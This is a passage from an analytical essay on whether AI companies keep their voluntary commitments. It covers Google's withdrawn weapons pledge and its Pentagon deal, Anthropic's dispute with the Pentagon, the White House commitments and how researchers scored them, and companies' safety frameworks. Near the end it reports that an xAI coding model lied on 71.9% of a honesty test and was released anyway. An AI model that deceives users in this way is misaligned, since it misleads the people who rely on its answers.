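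The board's earlier successes also expose a weakness in Biddle and colleagues' framework. The board got Axon to do things the company would probably not have done otherwise, which is power in Dahl's sense. But Axon's business did not depend on the board, and the company carried on without it, so on a strict reading of centrality the board was symbolic. Dependence on an office is a good sign that the office has power, but an office can have some influence even when the company does not depend on it. Bryson's hopes for Google's council were therefore not absurd, although Axon's board had four years, published reports and an agreed right to be consulted, and Google's council had none of these.

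Axon's next steps show how fragile this influence was. In September 2022 it created a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council under one of its executive vice presidents. A year later, The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found no public reports from the new council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon declined to make the council's members available for interview, and the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. Under the rule Biddle and colleagues propose, this lack of disclosure is a reason for suspicion.

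Axon had not given up on the drone either. In April 2023 it said it still saw long-term opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for police and military use. That September it told The Markup that the armed drone was still an early research concept and that it had nothing for sale. The resignations had helped delay the project, but they removed most of the people who had access to Axon's plans and were willing to criticise them publicly. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition, the feature the old board had persuaded the company to leave out.

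## Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018 Google published AI principles that included an unusually specific list of the kinds of AI it would not build, among them weapons and some forms of surveillance. Google's short-lived advisory council would have helped interpret these principles. Google dropped the list in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the American military's classified work.

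### Project Maven and the 2018 list

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI, some of it developed by Google, to analyse video from military drones. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports that the petition drew more than 4,000 signatures and that Google agreed not to renew the contract.

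Pichai published the principles on 7 June. Most resembled those of other companies, such as that AI should be socially beneficial and avoid unfair bias. But Google also listed four kinds of application that it would "not design or deploy", which gave critics something definite to look for. It said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

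Even the clause on weapons was hard to apply to Maven, the project that had prompted it. The clause covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage injures nobody, but an officer may use the results to choose a target. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) describes Maven as research into helping weapons systems identify targets, which the clause would probably have ruled out. Someone who saw Maven as a way to sort video could have concluded that the clause allowed it.

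The pledge still seems to have influenced Google for a time. Later in 2018 the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Turner (2026) attributes this decision to the principles in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required certifications, so the pledge may not have been the only reason.

Project Nimbus is a more doubtful case. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to Israel's public bodies. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract barred the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. But Biddle (2026) writes in The Intercept article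 *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the deal supplies Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools.

Google could argue that it had kept its pledge however customers used its cloud service, because the main purpose of a general cloud service is not to injure people. The weapons clause therefore did little to limit how customers used general-purpose tools. As AI models became general-purpose tools themselves, the clause covered less of what Google sold.

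### The 2025 revision, clause by clause

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the 2018 text with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The blog post announcing the change, *Responsible AI*, also contains the closest equivalents to the old exclusions.

| What Google would not pursue (2018) | Nearest equivalent (2025) | Could an outsider have checked the 2018 clause? |
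|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it | Google will assess whether the benefits substantially outweigh the potential risks | No. Google did the weighing and set no threshold |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury | None | Partly. A published or leaked contract to build a weapon would have shown a breach, but general-purpose tools were open to dispute |
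| Surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms" | None | Seldom. Google named no norms, and governments disagree about them |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Google's work will "stay consistent with" those principles | Seldom. A court ruling might help, but usually only Google and its customer know the purpose |

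Google thus removed the clause that outsiders had the best chance of checking and kept the balancing test, which they could not check. The new principles page also promises "appropriate human oversight" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025), but outsiders cannot check this either, because Google decides what is appropriate. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called the new commitments "imprecise" and urged Google to honour the old ones.

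Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote the blog post. They gave several reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and governments and international bodies had published frameworks that companies could share. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should win it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

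The spread of AI explains why Google might have wanted to revise its list of applications, but it does not justify dropping the refusal to design weapons. The national security argument is more relevant. If authoritarian governments are arming themselves with AI, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help may be less safe. Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, replies that accepting this argument does not require giving the Pentagon everything it asks for. Google could, for instance, supply AI for missile defence but not for choosing human targets without human control.

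### The classified agreement of 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google amended a Pentagon contract to make its Gemini models available on classified networks, Tom's Hardware reports. The original contract was worth $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. On 1 May the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with Google and seven other companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX. Its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no limits on weapons or surveillance.

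The full contract is classified, so the public knows its terms only from news reports. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes the contract's one sentence on limits, which says the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, or for mass surveillance inside the United States, unless humans exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google has no right to control or veto how the government uses the models. According to Tom's Hardware, Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

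Google told reporters that it remained committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner considers the contract's "should not" non-binding, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports the same criticism from others. Even if the sentence were binding, it would be weak, because read literally it permits mass surveillance of Americans with "appropriate" oversight and does not cover surveillance of people abroad. The word "lawful" may not add much either. Turner points out that legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind, so the laws may allow uses of AI that legislators would have restricted had they foreseen them.

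This wording does worse than the 2018 pledge on the five questions. More than 600 employees had urged Pichai to refuse classified work. According to The Decoder, their main argument was that Google's own representatives could not know how the military was using the technology. Turner guesses from the security rules for such networks that the models probably run on isolated servers inside military facilities. If he is right, neither Google nor outsiders would have evidence of a breach. Google reportedly cannot stop a use it objects to, and the published wording sets no consequence for a breach. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about how little the Pentagon was telling Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

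### Four resignations and Google's reply

Turner spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a plan for an internal review body, and sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never did, though he acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason he didn't know about. After Google signed, he left without another job.

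René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned over the Pentagon contracts. He said that Google's management had lost its moral compass (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, June 2026).

Two more resignations became public in October, when the BBC interviewed staff who had left Google DeepMind or were about to. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, gives a Chinese-language account of the BBC's report. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google's governance was not good enough for the company to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings. He thought Google could not veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them.

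Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on making electricity grids more efficient. She objected to Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle reports that she stopped work the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and later urged colleagues in her resignation letter to "stay human". Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Breese reports that Liguori later helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. Such clauses matter for auditing because employees may be the only people who can reveal that a company has broken a promise.

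Google told the BBC that it followed a consistent process for reviewing and signing contracts with public bodies around the world, which included complying with its AI principles and acceptable use policy. It said that employees could raise concerns safely and that it prohibited retaliation.

In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Turner, who is otherwise very critical, takes this as a sign that the review can sometimes stop a project. But a review can be consistent and still approve almost anything if its principles exclude very little. Google says the classified contract follows its principles, but these are the 2025 principles, which don't mention weapons.

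The four employees' resignations suggest that people with inside knowledge did not trust Google's safeguards. They are not evidence of any particular misuse, because the four could not have seen how the military used Gemini on classified networks. Four is also a small number for a company of Google's size, and far fewer than the dozens who left over Maven, although the BBC spoke to others who were leaving.

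### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, received the same demand as Google and refused it. The Pentagon had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

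Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, and the company refused on the 26th. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

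Anthropic lost much more than one contract because of its refusal. President Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Hegseth later retreated from the broadest version of the ban, according to Turner. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

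Because the government had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on one designation and called the government's record "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

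The government mainly argues that an army needs reliable suppliers. The majority in Washington found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government or turn down its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

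Critics can also object that elected officials and the law should set limits on the military. Voters can remove a government that abuses surveillance, but they have no say over a company's terms of use. This is a serious objection to letting suppliers make military policy, but a weaker defence of the designation, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, as it did in May. Anthropic also argued that the department was inconsistent in banning contractors from using Claude because of the risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

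Others might think Anthropic asked for too little. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans, and Turner regrets using similar wording in his own early petition. The company may also have had trouble checking whether the military respected its limits, and a binding prohibition gives a company grounds to object only if it learns of the breach. Turner writes that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

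### Why a promise kept at a cost is better evidence

In April 2026 Google and OpenAI both said they had red lines against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, much like Anthropic's. The companies would have been hard to tell apart from their public statements alone. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" because a company can make them just as easily whether or not it means them. Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets explains how a signal can be informative when it takes effort or money to send. Employers can learn something about a worker's ability from a difficult qualification if less able workers would find it too hard or expensive to obtain.

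The same reasoning applies to promises. Let *R* be the value to a company of the reputation it gains by keeping a promise, *M* the value its leaders place on keeping it for its own sake, and *C* the cost of keeping it, all in money. The company keeps the promise if

*R* + *M* > *C*

When *C* is zero, a company whose leaders don't care about the promise will still keep it to protect its reputation, so outsiders learn nothing about *M*. But if keeping the promise means giving up $200 million, and the reputation is worth $50 million, a company that keeps it must value the promise itself at more than $150 million.

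Anthropic's refusal is good evidence of commitment by this standard, particularly because the company knew of the threat beforehand. Turner describes the ultimatum as a choice between handing over the product and receiving the supply-chain label. Still, nobody outside the company knows *R*. The dispute brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity, and refusing might have been good business if its leaders expected to gain enough customers and recruits from it. The refusal also shows only that the company would accept a loss of about this size to keep these two limits. It might give way if the loss were larger or the promise were different.

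The inequality also helps explain why Google changed course, without assuming that its leaders became less ethical. In 2018, keeping the trust of thousands of angry employees mattered a lot to Google. By 2026, employees had lost much of that leverage, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the government's treatment of Anthropic had shown how a company might suffer for refusing. With *R* lower and *C* higher, a company could break a promise it had once kept even if *M* had stayed the same. The drone contest is fairly weak evidence in Google's favour, because the company gave up a chance at a prize rather than an existing contract.

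What Anthropic lost by keeping its limits is evidence that they were more than publicity, but it doesn't show that the limits were good. Someone who thinks they endanger soldiers can accept that the company was sincere and still want it to drop them.

### Is withdrawing a pledge ethics-washing?

Openly withdrawing a pledge is arguably the opposite of ethics-washing. Ethics-washing requires an appearance of restraint, and a company that deletes its promise gives up much of that appearance. Google could have kept the 2018 clause and signed the same contract, arguing that Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure people. That would have been more misleading. Critics who condemn a company more harshly for withdrawing a promise than for quietly ignoring it give other companies a reason to leave false promises on their websites.

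The opposing argument is that Google benefited from the pledge for almost seven years and dropped it when it became inconvenient. The pledge had helped to calm a staff revolt, and some people may have joined the company because of it. On this view, the pledge was flawed from the start because Google was free to change it, so it offered little protection when people needed it most. There was a hint of this freedom in the 2018 principles, which mentioned a "willingness to adapt our approach".

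Google was also less open about the withdrawal than it could have been. Its blog post said that it was updating the principles but didn't mention that it had dropped the promises on weapons and surveillance. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* identified the omission by comparing the new page with an archived copy. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed", although the exclusions they were worried about, on weapons and surveillance, were gone. The best defence of his remark is that the balancing test and the reference to international law survived in some form.

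Deleting the pledge was therefore more honest than keeping it, and the original pledge was more than ethics-washing if it helped keep Google out of a $10 billion contract. The assurances that followed are harder to defend, because a person who remembers the 2018 list and hears that a military contract complies with Google's AI principles could easily conclude that the principles still rule out weapons.

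Google could have avoided much of this confusion by quoting the clauses it was deleting and giving notice before they lapsed. Turner's proposal included a similar rule for its review body, which Google could have dissolved only after announcing the decision and disclosing any unfixed breaches the body had found.

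## The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023

In 2023 the American government persuaded leading AI companies to sign a shared set of eight voluntary commitments. No company could rewrite them alone, unlike the 2018 pledge that Google wrote and could delete by itself.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The table uses the July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

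| Commitment | What the companies promised | Limited to certain models? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts look for dangerous or harmful behaviour by attacking the model | Yes |
| Information sharing | Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | No |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and leaks | Yes |
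| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Yes |
| Watermarking | Help people tell whether AI generated a sound or image | Yes |
| Public reporting | Publish a model's capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests | Yes |
| Research on societal risks | Give priority to research on problems such as bias and loss of privacy | No |
| Society's challenges | Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | No |

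The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations, so a company could argue that a foreign or state law had ended its obligations.

### A scope that covered nothing on sale

In July, the five limited commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. The commitments therefore excluded every model the companies were selling on the day they signed. EDRM's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI from OpenAI* (2023), a legal commentary, mistakenly treated the named models as covered.

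A company could also keep releasing new models without having to test or report on them. Suppose the most powerful model on the market scores 100 on some scale, and a smaller developer's best model scores 70. If that developer then releases models that score 80 and 90, the promises cover neither, even if millions of people use them.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, nearly every major model since then would count, because AI has improved so quickly. If it refers to the day of release, only a model more powerful than all existing ones would count. The text contains no test for "overall more powerful" and no provision for who would apply one.

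In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold. The promises that were limited in scope now covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. The smaller developer's two new models would therefore be covered, but a cheaper model from the market leader that scored 95 would still be exempt, as would models already on sale.

The September text covered more models, but its commitments were weaker in places. Red-teamers had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and companies could share information in ways consistent with their contracts. The White House did not say whether the new scope also applied to the seven companies that had signed in July.

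### How researchers scored the companies

A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress on these promises, and all but Inflection replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check. It covered all 16 companies and used only what they had deliberately published up to 31 December 2024.

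The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, which produced 480 scores. They looked for evidence in each company's main documents, such as safety policies and model cards (reports on a model's abilities and limits), and used the AI search engine Perplexity to find more. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

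Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected if each person had answered "yes" at random half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

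The commitment on third-party reporting is a good example of how a promise became a score. Companies agreed to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in the bug bounty programmes they already had. (A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw.) Wang and colleagues turned this sentence into two indicators:

1. The company has set up a bounty, contest or prize that covers its flagship AI system, is open to outsiders, and comes with enough public information to judge how it works.
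2. The company has extended an existing bug bounty programme to its AI systems.

Microsoft satisfied both criteria, with a new AI bounty programme and another for its Copilot assistant that followed the terms of its existing programmes. Salesforce got 0% because it had not specified that its bug bounty programme covered its AI systems. Adobe got 50% because it had extended its existing programme to Firefly, its image generator, but had not set up a new one.

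That seems unfair to Adobe, because the companies promised to do either one thing or the other, and Adobe did one of them. Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta also lost half their marks for the same reason. If either action earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

### What the scores were

The companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

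| Commitment | Average score | Lowest-scoring indicator | Companies that satisfied it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Marking AI-generated audio | 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | Publishing evaluations of severe risks; publishing results of adversarial tests | 5 for each |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Giving trust and safety teams enough resources and authority | 2 |
| Information sharing | 53% | Regularly sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
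| Red-teaming | 35% | Testing for every danger on the White House's list | 2 |
| Society's challenges | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI | 0 |
| Third-party reporting | 34% | Setting up new bounties, contests or prizes | 4 |
| Model weights | 23% | Detecting threats from insiders | 2 |

In their public reporting, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models, but only five published evaluations of severe risks such as help with making weapons.

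Some of the high scores mean little because the promises didn't apply to the companies' products. Half the companies got full marks for watermarking because their flagship models don't produce audio or images. Palantir got full marks for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. This explains why the paper's abstract gives a lower average for model weights, 17% with 11 companies at zero, which is the result if Palantir gets no marks. Across the whole study, the companies received 36 points for promises that didn't apply to them. Without those points and the indicators they belong to, the companies satisfied just under 50% of the remaining indicators.

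The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Members automatically satisfied two of the information-sharing indicators, but they still led by about 30 percentage points without those two. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, averaging 69% compared with 45%.

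### Undisclosed is not the same as unfulfilled

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to make information public. But the companies also promised under the red-teaming commitment to disclose their testing and safety procedures. A company that did not disclose what it promised to publish broke that promise, but it may have fulfilled other commitments without disclosing the work.

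How suspicious outsiders should be of silence depends on how often a company that kept its promise would publish proof. Let *p* be the share of companies that keep a promise, and *d* the share of those that disclose the evidence. If companies that break the promise never produce convincing evidence, the probability that a silent company has kept it is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose half the companies keep each promise. A bug bounty is of little use unless outsiders know about it, so perhaps 95% of the companies that have one publicise it. A company that doesn't mention a bug bounty then has about a 5% chance of having one. But if only 20% of companies with a programme for detecting disloyal employees describe it publicly, a company that doesn't mention such a programme has a 44% chance of having one. These figures are invented, but they show why a zero for bug bounties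 is much stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero for protecting model weights.

Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every security measure could help thieves. But they reply that at least one company provided evidence for each of the three indicators on model weights, so others could probably disclose more without putting their models at risk. They also think it fair to judge companies on public evidence, because the companies made their promises publicly and control what they publish. These are good arguments for more disclosure, but they don't show that the companies that published no evidence had poor security.

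The researchers also seem to have applied one of these indicators unevenly. To get the point for limiting access, a company had to show that only staff who needed the weights for their jobs could reach them. Cohere failed because it had described limits on access to its cloud infrastructure, which the researchers did not count as limits on access to weights. Google passed, although the reason recorded for its score mentions only general access controls, not weights.

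A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either, because the evidence comes from the company. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They wanted to credit every constructive step because the White House had not explained what "protecting children" required.

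Some promises were a poor fit for the companies that made them. Meta, for example, lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models. The commitment to protect model weights covers only unreleased weights, so it applies to a Llama model only until Meta releases it. Meta's score of zero on this commitment is therefore less alarming than the same score would be for a company that never releases its weights.

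### Did signing change anything?

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed a company's conduct. The EDRM commentary had already concluded in 2023 that the commitments "just confirm" what the companies were doing. Some of the evidence in the study supports this view. Meta got two points for a climate partnership and a course on AI that it had described in 2022, the year before it signed. Salesforce's point for protecting children was based on a 2019 document about an industry task force.

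To measure the effect of signing, researchers would have to compare the signatories' conduct before and after they signed, preferably also comparing it with the conduct of similar companies that didn't sign. Even then, companies that already tested their models carefully might have been the most willing to promise to do so. Wang and colleagues suspect that the business practices of the companies that signed first may already have been closer to the commitments.

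The scores therefore can't show whether the companies engaged in ethics-washing. The study better supports a narrower charge, that some signatories claimed more than they had shown. Meta, for instance, said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting and required information that was not already public. They still gave Meta a point because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The wording of the promise did not settle whether Meta or the researchers were right.

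Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- The wording should be precise. Each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- Each commitment should suit the companies that sign it. A company that trains models needs different obligations from one that builds products with other companies' models. The White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.
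- The public should be able to verify compliance. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did for each commitment, and whether they would have done it anyway.

These proposals would make promises much easier to audit, but would not empower anyone to punish a company that broke one. A company's own account of what it would have done without signing is also weak evidence, because the company has an incentive to credit the commitments.

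### The commitments after Biden

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on the voluntary commitments. The companies' promises did not depend on that order or on who was president. After the November 2024 election, several companies had said their commitments had not changed, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*.

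By early March, however, Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its online transparency hub. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the deletion, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic then said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to the site showing how its work matched them. Its co-founder Jack Clark also said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

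Anthropic removed the text but said it would keep the promise, which Google did not say when it dropped its weapons pledge. The deletion alone is poor evidence that Anthropic's conduct changed. But it made the promise harder for the public to find, and the company explained the deletion only after others had noticed it.

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card or any other safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model was almost certainly within the scope of the White House commitments. Google could hardly deny this, because it was advertising the model as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks.

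Google first defended the release by calling it "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by the campaign group PauseAI. But anyone could use the model for free, and the commitment covered "all new significant model public releases", with no exception for experiments. Google published a model card about three weeks after the release. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report later.

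Google has a better defence, which is that the commitment sets no deadline, so a report published three weeks late still counts. But the stated purpose of the reports was to help people understand the systems they use, and people used Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks without one. The same defence would also seem to excuse a delay of a year.

OpenAI had also published its report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the tool. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to meet even these basic promises were releasing models too quickly, and that lawmakers would have to set enforceable rules. The dispute over Gemini continued into August, when British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at a 2024 summit in Seoul,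 according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

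## Safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

Under the White House commitments, companies promised to test their most powerful models but did not commit to any particular response to a bad result. A safety framework fills that gap. It is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

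Most frameworks have four parts. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might become able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Tests show whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must apply a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or better protection against theft. Someone then decides whether to release the model, delay it or stop developing it.

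### One threshold, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

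GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model on 3 September.

| Step | Who judged | What outsiders could see |
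|---|---|---|
| Threshold | OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical | The definition |
| Test | OpenAI, using its own evaluations and expert assessments | The conclusion, and the evaluations OpenAI published |
| Safeguard | A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can reject its advice | OpenAI's description of the safeguards, and how the released model behaves |
| Decision | OpenAI's management, with a committee of its board overseeing | The release, and OpenAI's explanation of it |

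Anyone with access to Astra can check whether it refuses to attack a website. But nobody outside OpenAI could show that the company had failed to minimise the risks "sufficiently", because the framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

The framework seems to have affected the release. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber tools and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These measures make the model less useful to customers. But the Critical label also advertised the model's power, and OpenAI still began selling the model 27 days after its first warning.

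### The Seoul commitments

Safety frameworks spread quickly after 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included companies from the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

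The frameworks varied in quality. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders and completed it in August, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project. The finished version included an unusually precise rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the rule did not apply to a model for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

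xAI's rule gave outsiders something they rarely get from a safety framework, which is a number to compare with a release. Its rivals' vaguer wording would have protected them from this embarrassment, so it would be a mistake to conclude that xAI was the only company to depart from its text.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues, who work with the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices from all the other frameworks would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified how much risk they would tolerate. The grades measure what companies wrote, not whether they followed it, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

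### Anthropic's promise to pause

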